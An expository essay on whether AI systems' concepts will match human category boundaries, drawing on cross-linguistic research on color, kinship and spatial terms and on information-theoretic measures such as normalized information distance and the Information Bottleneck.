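# Will the concepts AI systems learn have the same boundaries as human ones?

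## What it means for two systems to share a concept

Speakers of different languages do not always sort things into the same named kinds. Russian has two basic color words, *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones, where English has only "blue", and no single Russian word covers both. Russian children learn the two words early. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) point out in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* that adults must make this distinction to speak Russian in the ordinary way. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, list Ukrainian, Belarusian, Italian, Turkish, Greek, Maltese, Japanese and Thai as languages that also have two basic words for blue.

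Shades of blue run from pale to dark without a gap, so the light itself does not determine how an artificial intelligence (AI) system should learn to divide them. A system with one word for all of them would match English usage but not Russian, which has separate words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, can follow either language. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave it codes for 330 color samples and asked it to pick a name for each from a list of fifteen. When they asked in Russian, its usual answer was *siniy* for 18 samples and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. When they asked in English, it did not split the blues this way.

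A system can learn to name things by both divisions and use whichever the speaker needs, but this doesn't settle how it groups things when nobody has asked for a name. That matters because people use human categories both to instruct AI systems and to check the results. A difference over blue tiles is harmless, but if a system's nearest equivalent of "damage" or "permission" has different boundaries from the human concept, the system can apply an instruction to the wrong cases, and a report in the same words will not reveal the mistake. Researchers use the term "ontology mismatch" for cases where an AI's concepts don't correspond to those of its users.

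### The word and what lies behind it

A *category* is the set of things grouped under one word or concept. The categories that together cover a domain such as color or kinship make up a *category system*, and a *boundary* is where one category ends and the next begins. "Concept" is harder to define. In *Where are the Concepts?*, Malt, Gennari and colleagues summarize its usual meaning in psychology as a stable unit of knowledge in long-term memory that stands for a meaningful set of things and is used to build more complex thoughts. Under a looser definition that also fits machines, a *concept* is whatever a mind or a model uses internally to treat different things as the same kind.

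Malt and colleagues argue that researchers should not infer concepts directly from words, as most of their field does, usually with English nouns. Naming varies so much between languages that, if words revealed concepts directly, speakers of different languages would have largely different concepts. Most of the evidence they collect suggests otherwise. Speakers of three languages named ordinary household containers differently but largely agreed about which ones were similar. A comparison of 17 languages found that people sorted colors in much the same way while naming them quite differently. Some experiments do show small effects of language on such judgments. Malt and colleagues still treat words as evidence, because they think that naming patterns pooled across languages can reveal a shared understanding that no single language shows.

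Researchers can examine the computation behind a neural network's use of a word. A network is a large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. To train it, researchers show it examples, measure its error and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce that error, many millions of times over. For a language model, the examples are text and the task is to predict missing or upcoming words. Between input and output, the network computes long lists of intermediate values, and the list that a given input produces is its *internal representation* of that input.

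A system can use a word correctly without representing its meaning as people do. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) asked 39 language models to name colors in English. The best models came close to English speakers when given each color as sRGB values, the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen emits. Every model struggled when given the same colors as CIELAB coordinates, a scale on which distances better match the differences people see. Imel and Zaslavsky interpret this as a key difference between how the models and people represent color. Familiarity may explain part of it, since web pages pair color names with sRGB values far more often than with CIELAB coordinates. Even so, a person who can name a color can still name it when someone describes it on a scale closer to human vision.

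Words can also change how a system represents the things they name. Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026), in *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, simulated 12 areas of the human cortex in 16 networks. They first exposed the networks to two blues and two greens without names. Then they copied each network twice, teaching one copy a separate label for each blue, as in Russian, and the other a single label for both, as in English. Afterwards, the two blues produced similar activity in the "English" copies and distinct activity in the "Russian" ones. The researchers had set the initial overlap between the two shades by hand, so the simulation shows only a possible mechanism. Still, it means that a system trained mainly on human language could pick up some human groupings in its internal representations as well as in its vocabulary.

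### Boundary agreement

The prediction that AI systems and people will "converge" on the same concepts could mean any of four things. *Boundary agreement* means that two systems put the same cases in the same categories. *Equal efficiency* means that they make equally good trade-offs between keeping distinctions few and conveying a lot of information, even if their boundaries differ. *Representational similarity* means that the same pairs of items tend to be close together or far apart in both systems' representations. *Translatability* means that one system's concept can be computed from the other's concepts. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another, and a few small cases show how one can hold without another.

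Boundary agreement needs a measure, and the usual one comes from information theory. Take eight color chips, four green and four blue, with two light and two dark chips in each hue, and suppose that speakers refer to all eight equally often. Speaker A has two words, "green" and "blue". The *entropy* of A's words is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which word A will use:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of occasions on which A uses a given word. A uses each of two words half the time, which gives 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Speaker B has separate words for light and dark blue, as Russian does, and so uses three words, with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives 1.5 bits.

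*Mutual information* is the number of bits that one speaker's word for a chip supplies about the other speaker's word for it:

I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

The last term is the entropy of the two words taken as a pair. Only three pairs ever occur (green with green, blue with light blue, blue with dark blue), again with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so H(A,B) is 1.5 bits and the mutual information is 1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1 bit. The *normalized information distance* (NID) turns this into a score between 0, for identical systems, and 1, for unrelated ones:

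NID = 1 − I(A;B) / max(H(A), H(B))

For A and B it is 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33. The table compares speaker A with four possible partners.

| The other speaker's system | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information with A (bits) | NID from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| green / blue | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| green / light blue / dark blue | 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| green plus one of A's blue chips / the other blues | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
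| light / dark, whatever the hue | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Here, one stray chip raises NID more than an extra category does, because NID reflects how well one speaker's words predict the other's, and B's extra word never conflicts with anything A says. The increase also depends on the number of chips. With 330 chips split evenly between two words, a single stray chip gives an NID of only about 0.03.

Real languages often draw boundaries that cross each other. English speakers separate "in" from "on" regardless of how tightly things fit. In an example that Malt and colleagues take from the linguist Melissa Bowerman, Korean speakers use *kkita* for tight containment and for attachment, *nehta* for loose containment and *nohta* for loose support. If the four combinations of in or on with tight or loose were equally common, the mutual information would be 0.5 bits and the NID 0.67. That is twice the distance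 between A and B, although in both comparisons one vocabulary has two words and the other has three.

Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, recommend NID over other measures because it is a true distance and makes better use of the range from 0 to 1. They also warn that two groupings can agree by chance, so scores need correcting when there are few items relative to the number of categories. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, use a version of NID that lets an item belong to a category by degree, because speakers of the same language often disagree about what to call a color chip.

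It would be strange to require an AI's concept boundaries to match people's exactly, because people's own boundaries shift with context. When Martinovic and colleagues showed Russian speakers a set of blues with more light shades in it, the boundary between *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue) moved towards the lighter end. A set with more dark shades moved it towards the darker end. The boundary between *goluboy* and green did not move in either case. A system that misplaces the boundary between the two blues by one shade is therefore doing what a Russian speaker would do in a different context.

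### Equal efficiency

The *complexity* of a category system is the mutual information between the meanings speakers have in mind and the words they choose. Its *accuracy* is the mutual information between those words and the things they refer to. Adding words raises both, so every vocabulary is a compromise between simplicity and accuracy.

In the eight-chip example, speaker A divides the chips by hue, and the speaker in the table's last row divides them by lightness. If differences of hue and of lightness are equally easy to see, the two systems have the same complexity and accuracy by symmetry, yet their NID is 1. Two systems can therefore be equally efficient without agreeing on any boundary. Actual languages differ less than that, but they can also be efficient with different categories. Zaslavsky and colleagues examined color naming in American English and in 110 languages of non-industrialized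 societies, and found that all of them were close to the best available trade-offs between complexity and accuracy, as calculated with the Information Bottleneck, a method for finding such optima. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on a game in which one had to signal a color to the other, and the resulting codes had trade-offs strikingly similar to those of human languages. We can't tell from that result alone whether any network drew a boundary where an English speaker does.

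Equal boundaries do not ensure equal efficiency either, because efficiency depends on what people talk about. Suppose a second community draws the same line between green and blue as A but refers to blue things nine times out of ten. Its words then have an entropy of 0.47 bits instead of 1, and it might do better with a second word for blue and a vaguer one for green.

### Representational similarity

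To compare two representations, a researcher measures how far apart each system places every pair of items and then checks whether the two lists of distances are correlated. If one system puts three shades at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from one another and another system puts them at 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect, even though none of the distances match. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), comparing how items cluster can reveal a geometry shared by a brain and a model, or by two models, without anyone having to match their parts one to one. But a single score is coarse. As *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes, it indicates how similar two representations are, but not in what ways they are similar or why.

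Two systems can also agree on how similar colors are and still draw the boundaries between them differently, since a smooth gradient of shades can be cut anywhere. Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colors, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with human ones. When they replaced the usual screen codes with CIELAB coordinates, the correlation held up and the ratings still followed the human color wheel. But when they asked GPT-4 to name colors, the same replacement made its answers clearly less human, and its names no longer followed human boundaries. These are answers to prompts, not readings of internal values, but they show that one kind of agreement can occur without the other. Two systems might also agree on a name but not on similarity, if both call turquoise "green" although one places it close to sky blue and the other close to grass.

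### Translatability

Russian has basic words for light blue (*goluboy*) and dark blue (*siniy*), while English uses a phrase for each. Winawer and colleagues asked Russian speakers to sort 20 shades of blue into *goluboy* and *siniy*, and English speakers to sort the same shades into light and dark blue. The average boundary fell at position 8.7 for the Russian speakers and 8.6 for the English speakers. So the Russian categories match the English concepts of light and dark blue almost perfectly, even though English has no basic word for either.

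The remaining differences are harder to establish. In the main experiment, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster at choosing which of two similar blues matched a target when the two fell on opposite sides of their boundary. English speakers showed no such advantage, and the Russian speakers lost theirs while silently rehearsing digits, which suggests that the words themselves produced it. Martinovic and colleagues repeated the matching task with more trials per pair of colors and found no advantage at the boundary between the two blues, though they did find one between *goluboy* and green. They suspect that the earlier effect came from slow responses to dark shades, which are harder to tell apart. In their data, Russian speakers still switched from one word to the other more sharply than English speakers switched from "dark blue" to "light blue".

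Translation can also work in only one direction. Russian *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue) both translate as "blue", but the word "blue" alone does not determine which Russian word fits. English speakers can still choose the right one when they see the color, because they can distinguish shades that they ordinarily call by the same name. An AI can likewise apply a human word correctly only if its internal representation keeps the distinction the word depends on. If training has merged the two cases, no rule applied to the representation can separate them.

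The length of the translation also matters. "Light blue" is two words, and *kkita* can be translated with a short phrase about things that fit tightly. But a system's concept might correspond to a human one only through a rule with thousands of exceptions, which would be of little use to a person checking the system's work. Some theorists expect translations to be short because, in their view, the world contains natural latents, which are hidden variables that explain how its parts depend on one another. Very different learners would therefore have reason to pick them up.

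## How human languages divide color, kin and space

Researchers who have collected words from hundreds of languages find that languages draw the boundaries of concepts differently, but within limits. Speakers of different languages have much the same eyes, brains and bodies, so if the world supplied concepts ready-made, their languages would be the most likely to share them. The best data are on color, kinship and space, because researchers can compare how languages name the same color chips, family relationships or pictures without relying on the words of any one language.

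### Colors with common centers

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay compared 20 languages and argued that color naming is far from arbitrary. Kay and Cook describe the method in *World Color Survey*. Berlin and Kay first asked a speaker for the language's *basic color terms*, the smallest set of simple words the speaker could use to name any color. Then they laid out 329 color chips under clear acetate (40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus nine chips from black to white). For each term, the speaker used a grease pencil to mark every chip the term could name, then its best examples.

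Berlin and Kay concluded that all languages draw their basic color terms from the same eleven categories, which English calls black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and gray. Languages add these terms in a partly fixed order. A language with only two terms separates light colors from dark ones, and the third term is for red. Green and yellow follow in either order, then blue, then brown, and the remaining four come last.

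Anthropologists objected to Berlin and Kay's sample. Kay and Regier (2003) concede in *Resolving the question of color naming universals* that 17 of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies, most were represented by a single speaker, and all the speakers lived around San Francisco and knew English. The anthropologist John Lucy objected more fundamentally that, because Berlin and Kay judged by eye which categories matched, they decided which "color" a foreign category counted as and were bound to find universals.

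Kay and his colleagues began the World Color Survey (WCS) in 1976 to test the claims on better data. Linguist-missionaries of SIL International interviewed speakers of 110 unwritten languages from 45 families, on average 24 people per language, and looked for people who spoke no other language. They showed each person 330 color chips, one at a time in a fixed random order, and asked for a short name for each. The person then saw all the chips together and picked the best example of each term. The fieldworkers now used these answers to decide which names were basic, instead of settling the list beforehand.

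Kay and Regier used these data to answer Lucy. They reduced each term to a point on the CIELAB scale, the average position of the chips that speakers called by that name. They then measured how far the terms of different languages lay from one another:

D = Σ min d(c, c*)

For each color term in one language, they measured the distance to the nearest term in another language. They added up these distances over all terms and all pairs of languages to get D, so a low D means that terms from different languages cluster together. To find what D would be by chance, they rotated each language's terms around the color circle by a random angle and recalculated D, and did this 1,000 times. The rotation keeps the spacing of terms within a language but removes any agreement between languages. The real D was lower than all 1,000 random ones. The World Color Survey terms were also closer to those of Berlin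 and Kay's original languages than expected by chance, so industrialization is a poor explanation for the similarity.

Speakers of different languages agree even more on *focal colors*, the chips they choose as best examples. Regier, Kay and Cook (2005), in *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories*, counted these choices across the World Color Survey. The lightest chip was chosen 2,048 times and the darkest 1,988. The other peaks were at a yellow (752), a red (668), a green (351) and a blue (253), all close to an English speaker's best examples. Best examples clustered more tightly across languages than category averages did.

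The order in which languages add terms has also broadly held up. In *Number of Non-Derived Basic Colour Categories*, Kay and Maffi sorted 120 languages, most of them from the WCS, by how they treat green and blue. In 68 of them a single term covers both, which linguists call "grue". Another 30 separate the two as English does, 15 group both with black, and seven do something else. Red and yellow have separate terms in 98 of the languages, and Kay and Maffi know of no language that separates green from blue but keeps red and yellow together. They place 83 percent of the WCS languages on a single path from a few broad terms to separate ones for black, white, red, yellow, green and blue, on which green and blue separate last. But the survey recorded each language at only one time, so the path is mostly inferred from comparing languages, some of which seem to be halfway between two types.

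### Colors with different boundaries

Two color categories can have the same center but different edges, so none of this determines where one color word gives way to the next. The *relativist* position starts from the edges and holds that language determines the boundaries, and that speakers come to see and remember colors accordingly. The *universalist* position holds that shared features of human perception organize the categories, whatever the local vocabulary.

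The main relativist evidence comes from Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic color terms. Its word *nol* covers green, blue and purple, and *wor* covers yellow, orange, brown and some greens, so the line between them runs through the middle of what English speakers call green. In 1972 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider reported that the Dani of New Guinea, who had two basic color terms, remembered the focal colors of English better than other colors. *Color categories are not universal* (Roberson, Davies and Davidoff, 2000) found no such advantage among Berinmo speakers after correcting for guessing. It did find *categorical perception*, meaning that people tell two shades apart more easily when the shades belong to different categories, but speakers of English and Berinmo showed it only at the boundaries of their own language.

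A single remote community is weak evidence, so Roberson, Davidoff and colleagues, in *Color categories*, studied the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in northern Namibia. The Himba language then also had five basic color terms, but its speakers live in open desert and scrub rather than forest. In one task, 12 Himba adults saw three chips at a time and said which two looked most alike, "in the way that brothers look like each other". Near the boundary between *dumbu* (yellows and beiges) and *burou* (greens and blues), 76 percent of their choices fitted the Himba categories. English speakers, who have no boundary there, performed at chance. The Berinmo boundary between *nol* and *wor* is only slightly offset from the Himba one, yet each group's choices followed its own boundary. The groups were small, but the result is hard to explain by eyesight or by the number of basic color terms, since both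 languages had five.

Regier and colleagues accept that the boundaries differ and try to derive them from the shared centers. They noticed that the categories of Berinmo look much like those of Yaminahua, a language of Peru. They built a model that puts a bell-shaped curve around each focal color a language uses and gives every chip the name of the curve that is highest at that point. The model named 90 percent of the chips as Berinmo speakers do when it used the five Berinmo focal colors, and 84 percent when it used the peaks of the worldwide data instead. The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Regier and colleagues adjusted the width of all five curves to the Berinmo data. Conversely, according to *Focal colors across languages are representative members of color categories*, a statistical model can predict the centers, or best examples, in 112 languages from the extent of the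 categories. So it remains unclear whether the centers determine the boundaries or the other way around.

Vocabulary can also change quickly. By the time Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues tested Himba speakers for *Categorical Color Perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*, the language had seven basic terms, including *grine* for green, probably borrowed from the neighboring Herero. The Himba had split grue, as the sequence predicts, though with a word of European origin. They still had no word for purple, so *serandu* (reds) bordered directly on *burou*. The researchers asked 43 Himba speakers to find the odd-colored square among twelve. The speakers were 47 milliseconds faster when its color was across the *serandu*/*burou* boundary from the others than when all the colors were on the same side. British participants, who had different names for the two colors in every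 pair, were 16 milliseconds faster on the same comparison. The Himba words could therefore explain about 30 milliseconds of the Himba speakers' 47-millisecond difference, in searches that took them roughly 800 milliseconds.

Some languages hardly divide colors at all. Levinson argues in *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms*, using a language of Papua New Guinea, that speakers need not treat color as a single domain in which everything has a name. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) report that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, left many color tiles unnamed and agreed little on names for the rest. But when the researchers pooled the answers, they found rough versions of the familiar color categories, spread across different people's vocabularies.

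### Kinship

Relatives, unlike colors, come in discrete kinds, so researchers can count the kinship systems that languages could have and compare them with the ones they do have. Passmore, Barth and colleagues (2023) assembled 210,903 kin terms from 1,229 languages in *Kinbank*, mostly from ethnographies, grammars and word lists. English translations would have imposed English categories, so they recorded each term on a grid of 115 positions such as "man's younger brother". In Kayardild, an Australian language, *kularrint* means a sibling of the opposite sex. It covers a man's sister and a woman's brother on the grid, and English has no single word for both except "sibling".

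English speakers use "aunt" for a sister of either parent, whether she is older or younger than that parent. Speakers of northern Vietnamese use *bác* for an older sister of either parent, *cô* for the father's younger sister and *dì* for the mother's younger sister. Hindi speakers divide uncles similarly. *Predictive Structure Emerges During the Generalisation of Kin Terms to New Referents* (Hallam, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) lists *māmā* for the mother's brother, *tāū* for the father's older brother and *cācā* for his younger one. Hawaiian, by contrast, has one word, *makuakane*, for the father and all the brothers of both parents.

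The usual classification of kinship systems goes back to the anthropologist George Murdock, who in 1949 sorted them into six types by their words for cousins. The classification depends on a distinction that English lacks, between *parallel cousins*, who are the children of a father's brother or a mother's sister, and *cross-cousins*, who are the children of a father's sister or a mother's brother.

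| Murdock's type | Words for cousins |
|---|---|
| Hawaiian | The same as for brothers and sisters |
| Eskimo (includes English) | Separate from siblings, with no division by kind of cousin |
| Sudanese | Different words for different kinds of cousin |
| Iroquois | Parallel cousins are "siblings", cross-cousins have their own words |
| Crow | Like Iroquois, but the father's sister's children share words with the father and his sister |
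| Omaha | Like Iroquois, but the mother's brother's children share words with the mother and her brother |

Hallam and colleagues report growing doubts about this scheme, which they think fails to capture how kinship systems vary. Still, the Crow and Omaha types show that languages can put people of different generations in one category, so a rule against doing so can't explain the limits. A rule against grouping the sexes together can't explain them either, since Indonesian *kakak* means an older sibling of either sex.

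Languages use only a few of the possible ways to group siblings. Sex and relative age together give four kinds of sibling, which can be grouped in 15 ways. English groups them by sex. Other languages group them by relative age and ignore sex. Sara Nerlove and Kimball Romney found 21 of these among 245 languages, according to Seifart (2017) in *Kinship systems that distinguish age but not gender*. Turkish separates older from younger siblings and distinguishes sex only among the older ones. An older brother is *ağabey* and an older sister is *abla*, but a younger sibling of either sex is *kardeş*. Gil (2017), in the same discussion, reports that this type accounts for almost 10 percent of a sample that Murdock published in 1968.

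Many languages, including Kayardild, also distinguish siblings by the speaker's sex. This makes eight kinds of sibling, which can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Passmore and colleagues note that Nerlove and Romney needed only 12 types of grouping to cover 98 percent of the languages they observed.

Part of the pattern is a tendency toward symmetry. Kemp (2026), in *Symmetry in category systems across languages*, calls a sibling system symmetric if swapping male with female, or older with younger, leaves the grouping unchanged. The four kinds of sibling (older and younger brothers and sisters) can't be grouped symmetrically under three terms. In 1,172 sibling systems from Kinbank, Kemp found that three-term systems were less common than either two-term or four-term ones. This is only a tendency, since Turkish has three terms. Symmetry also doesn't explain everything, because a system with one word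 for older brothers and younger sisters, and another for younger brothers and older sisters, would be fully symmetric by Kemp's definition.

Hallam and colleagues found another regularity in 731 languages, between the words for one generation and those for the next. If a language uses the same term for a father and his brother, it would be awkward to call the child of one "sibling" and the child of the other "cousin", because a speaker could not work out the child's term from the parent's. To test whether languages avoid such mismatches, the researchers shuffled each language's words for siblings and cousins 1,000 times. Real systems were, on the whole, more predictable from one generation to the next than their shuffled versions. They also point out that no known language has a word that means only "niece and grandson". Italian *nipote* comes close, but it also covers nephews and granddaughters.

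A society's marriage rules may help explain some kinship systems, but the evidence for a general link is mixed, even within one language family. The Yanomamö of the Amazon marry cross-cousins, and *Logical word learning* suggests that the importance of such marriages may offset the extra complexity of separating cross-cousins from parallel ones. *No universals in the cultural evolution of kinship terminology* reports strong evidence that Iroquois-type systems and a preference for cousin marriage evolved together in the Bantu languages of Africa. Passmore and colleagues also studied Bantu languages, but they tested cross-cousin marriage against a closely related feature, a word shared by the father and his brother but not the mother's brother, and found no evidence of a link.

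### Space

Korean and Dutch both depart from the English division into "in" and "on". Korean has verbs for tight and loose fit, and Dutch splits English "on", using *op* for a cup on a table and *aan* for a coat on a hook. Melissa Bowerman and the psycholinguist Soonja Choi compared spatial words across languages and found that containment and support are not obvious starting points for everyone.

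| Placing | English | Dutch | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cup on a table | on | op | nohta |
| a coat on a hook | on | aan | kelta |
| an apple in a bowl | in | in | nehta |
| a cap on a pen | on | op | kkita |
| a book in a tight case | in | in | kkita |

If these five actions were equally common, the normalized information distance from English would be 0.36 for Dutch and 0.70 for Korean. Each Dutch category falls within a single English one, while Korean *kkita* covers one action from each side of the English boundary.

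Levinson, Meira and colleagues (2003) showed speakers of nine unrelated languages a standard set of 71 line drawings and asked where one object was in relation to another. The languages did not share a common set of categories, but their words did not group the drawings at random. According to Carstensen's *Précis of Universals and variation in language and thought*, Levinson and colleagues proposed that a hierarchy of spatial notions underlies the different systems, much like the sequence Berlin and Kay proposed for color. *Spatial terms reflect near-optimal spatial categories* also describes the evidence as a mixture of universal tendencies and local convention, and explains that mixture by efficiency.

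Languages also differ in their *frame of reference*, the system of directions that speakers use to locate things. An English speaker says a pen is to the left of a stapler. A speaker of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, uses compass directions where English has left and right, even for things on a table, so the pen might be north of the stapler. Speakers of Tseltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, may say the pen is uphill of the stapler. These systems also have regularities. Among 90 sets of compass terms in Australian languages, Kemp found a strong preference for exactly four terms.

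The words for "this" and "that" mark the closest thing to a universal boundary. In one experiment, 874 speakers of 29 languages sat at a long table, thinking they were taking a memory test. The experimenter put a colored shape at one of six distances, from 25 centimeters to 3 meters, and the speaker pointed at it and named it with a phrase such as "this black cross". Every language had a term that speakers used mainly for things within reach. On average, 74 percent of its uses were for shapes at 25 or 50 centimeters, 18 percent for shapes about halfway down the table and 8 percent for shapes at the far end. In eight languages, including Japanese, Italian and Mandarin, the choice of term also depended slightly on whether the listener sat beside the speaker or opposite.

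The researchers conclude that all 29 languages distinguish what the speaker can reach from what the speaker cannot. Their data fit that conclusion but do not prove it, because they placed nothing between 50 and 150 centimeters away and so could not separate the effect of reach from that of distance. To separate the two, they rely on earlier experiments in which English speakers who pointed with a tool used "this" for things as far away as the end of the tool. The researchers also found significant differences between individual speakers in every language, which casts doubt on comparisons based on a few people per language. The most systematic earlier comparison of such words used three to six.

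### From words to thoughts

Surveys of naming can establish the range of human category systems if they sample a wide enough set of languages. Counting languages can mislead, because related languages may have inherited the same system from a common ancestor. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, and Jordan (2011) argues that it has held back the study of kin terms. Kemp's statistical models correct for it, and the preference for even numbers of kin terms remains after this correction. Gaps in the record are weaker evidence than recorded systems, since even Kinbank, a database of kin terms, covers only about 15 percent of known languages. A system may be missing because people cannot learn it, because no community has needed it, or because it died out before linguists could record it.

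How closely people's thinking follows their vocabulary seems to depend on the domain. Carstensen describes experiments in which speakers of English, Dutch, Chichewa (a Bantu language) and Máíhɨki (a language of Peru) sorted spatial scenes into piles. The four languages differ greatly in how finely they divide such scenes, but all four groups sorted them about equally finely. The Chichewa and Máíhɨki speakers' piles were closer to a model of efficient sorting common to all people than to the categories in their own languages.

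Behavior does follow language when it comes to frames of reference. In a typical task, a person looks at a row of toys, turns around to face another table and sets up the row again. People who think in terms of left and right keep the same toy on their left, while people who think in compass directions keep the same toy at the north end, which reverses the row from their point of view. The frame people prefer in speech predicts the frame they use in such tasks better than any of a broad set of demographic factors.

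That is still a correlation, so Carstensen tested whether language was the cause. Apes and toddlers share a default frame that differs from the one English-speaking adults use. If adults use a different frame only because they are silently using words, they should return to the default when their language is occupied. Carstensen kept adults' language occupied during the task and found no such shift. The result could mean either that language does not cause the difference or that learning a language changes spatial thinking in a way that is hard to undo.

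An AI system therefore has no single human boundary to converge on, whether between green and blue, between "in" and "on" or between siblings and cousins. But human languages vary within limits. Their best examples of colors are similar, they use a small fraction of the possible ways to group siblings, and those tested so far have a word for things within reach. A model that put a color boundary through the middle of green would differ from English but not from Berinmo, while a model with a category containing only nieces and grandsons would match no language on record.

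## Why languages divide the world as they do: models of efficient communication

Human languages use only a small fraction of the category systems they could have. One explanation, proposed by researchers who study *efficient communication*, is that languages settle on good compromises between accuracy, which listeners need, and simplicity, which makes words easy to learn and remember. Languages differ, on this view, because several compromises are about equally good. If this is right, some of the limits on human categories come from a problem that other communicators also face, and anyone who states that problem exactly can calculate which boundaries solve it.

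### The Information Bottleneck model

Much recent work uses the Information Bottleneck (IB) to state the problem. IB is a general method for compressing data while keeping the relevant part, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek devised in 1999. Zaslavsky and colleagues, including Tishby, turned it into a game between a speaker and a listener.

Suppose the speaker is thinking of a color chip, u. How often people need to refer to a chip is its *communicative need*, which is higher for some chips than others. Since nobody sees or remembers a shade perfectly, the speaker's *meaning*, m, is a probability distribution over the chips, highest for u, lower for similar shades and close to zero for very different ones. The speaker then picks a word, w, with probability q(w|m).

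The listener hears only the word. An ideal listener knows the speaker's habits, so the best guess is the average of all the meanings the word could express, weighted by how likely each one is:

m̂(u) = Σ q(m|w) m(u)

If "blue" covers many shades, this average is spread over all of them and the listener has only a rough idea of the chip.

In these symbols, the complexity of the vocabulary is

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / q(w)]

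Here p(m) is how often a meaning comes up and q(w) is how often the speaker uses a word overall. If the speaker uses one word for everything, both q(w|m) and q(w) are 1, so the complexity is zero. Complexity is highest when every meaning has its own word.

The accuracy, I(W;U), can be written as

I(W;U) = I(M;U) − E[D(M‖M̂)]

The first term is everything the speaker knows about the chip, which doesn't depend on the choice of words. The second is the information loss. E is the average over all conversations, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures, in bits, how far the listener's reconstruction is from the speaker's meaning. D is zero when the two are identical.

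The best vocabulary is the one that minimizes

F = I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

where β sets how much accuracy is worth. Along the curve of best systems, one more bit of accuracy costs β bits of complexity. When β is 1 or less, the best choice is a single word for everything. A word depends on the chip only through the speaker's meaning, so accuracy can never exceed complexity. F is therefore at least (1 − β) times the complexity, which is never negative, and a single word already brings F to zero. As β rises, the best vocabularies make more distinctions, until every meaning has its own word. Plotting the accuracy of these vocabularies against their complexity gives a curve that no vocabulary can rise above.

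The boundaries between categories follow from a rule that all the best systems obey:

q(w|m) ∝ q(w) exp(−β D(m‖m̂))

A speaker should favor words that are common and that lead the listener close to the intended meaning. The boundary between two equally common words falls where both would mislead the listener to the same degree. Near that point the speaker might use either word, so the boundary is blurred. It becomes sharper as β increases.

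To measure how far a language is from the curve, researchers use the *deviation from optimality*:

ε = min (F − F*) / β

F* is the lowest possible value of F for a given β, and the minimum is over all values of β. If the language and the best system are equally complex, this minimum is how much less accurate the language is than the best system.

### Color

Color suits the model because researchers have already measured how similar colors look. Zaslavsky and colleagues took distances from the CIELAB scale and gave each color chip a bell-shaped probability distribution, whose width they set by the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart. They had no record of how often people talk about each chip, so they inferred these frequencies for each language from its naming data and averaged them across languages. Then they compared American English and the languages of the World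 Color Survey (WCS) with the curve.

To guard against overfitting, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the languages and estimated the needs from the rest. The languages set aside deviated from the optimum by 0.18 bits on average, compared with 0.70 under an older model that measures complexity by the number of frequent color terms.

A small deviation shows only that a language is efficient, so they also compared category boundaries. For each language, they found the best-fitting β and measured the normalized information distance (NID) between the language's categories and those of the optimal system for that β. The average was 0.18, compared with 0.47 under the older model. Only β varies between languages in this comparison, so this one parameter accounts for much of the difference between, say, a language with four color terms and one with eleven.

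The model's best systems also have blurred boundaries and often leave large areas of color without a consistent name, as real languages do (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018, *Information-Theoretic efficiency and semantic variation*). As β rises, the categories split in sudden steps that resemble Berlin and Kay's sequence of color terms. The exception is the best three-term system, which differs from the ones people use, as Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) point out in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*.

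The efficiency of a language's color categories depends on where their boundaries fall, not only on how tidy the categories are. Researchers test this with a rotation like Kay and Regier's. They shift all of a language's color names around the hue circle by one hue, then by two, and so on, which gives 39 variants of each language's system. If position made no difference, the real system would be more efficient than all 39 variants about one time in 40. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, found that this was true of 93 percent of the real systems. Position matters because perceptual color space is uneven. The most vivid yellows are light, for example, while the most vivid blues are dark, so boundaries that separate colors well in one position separate them badly in another.

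Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, avoid this test. It rotates categories on the chart of color chips but measures distances in CIELAB, so a category that is compact before the rotation can be distorted after it. Some of that distortion is the lopsidedness the hypothesis relies on. The distortion also can't have been severe, because Imel and Zaslavsky found that the rotated categories were still highly *convex*, meaning that most of what lies between two members of a category also belongs to it. Only 13 percent of the real systems were more convex than all their variants.

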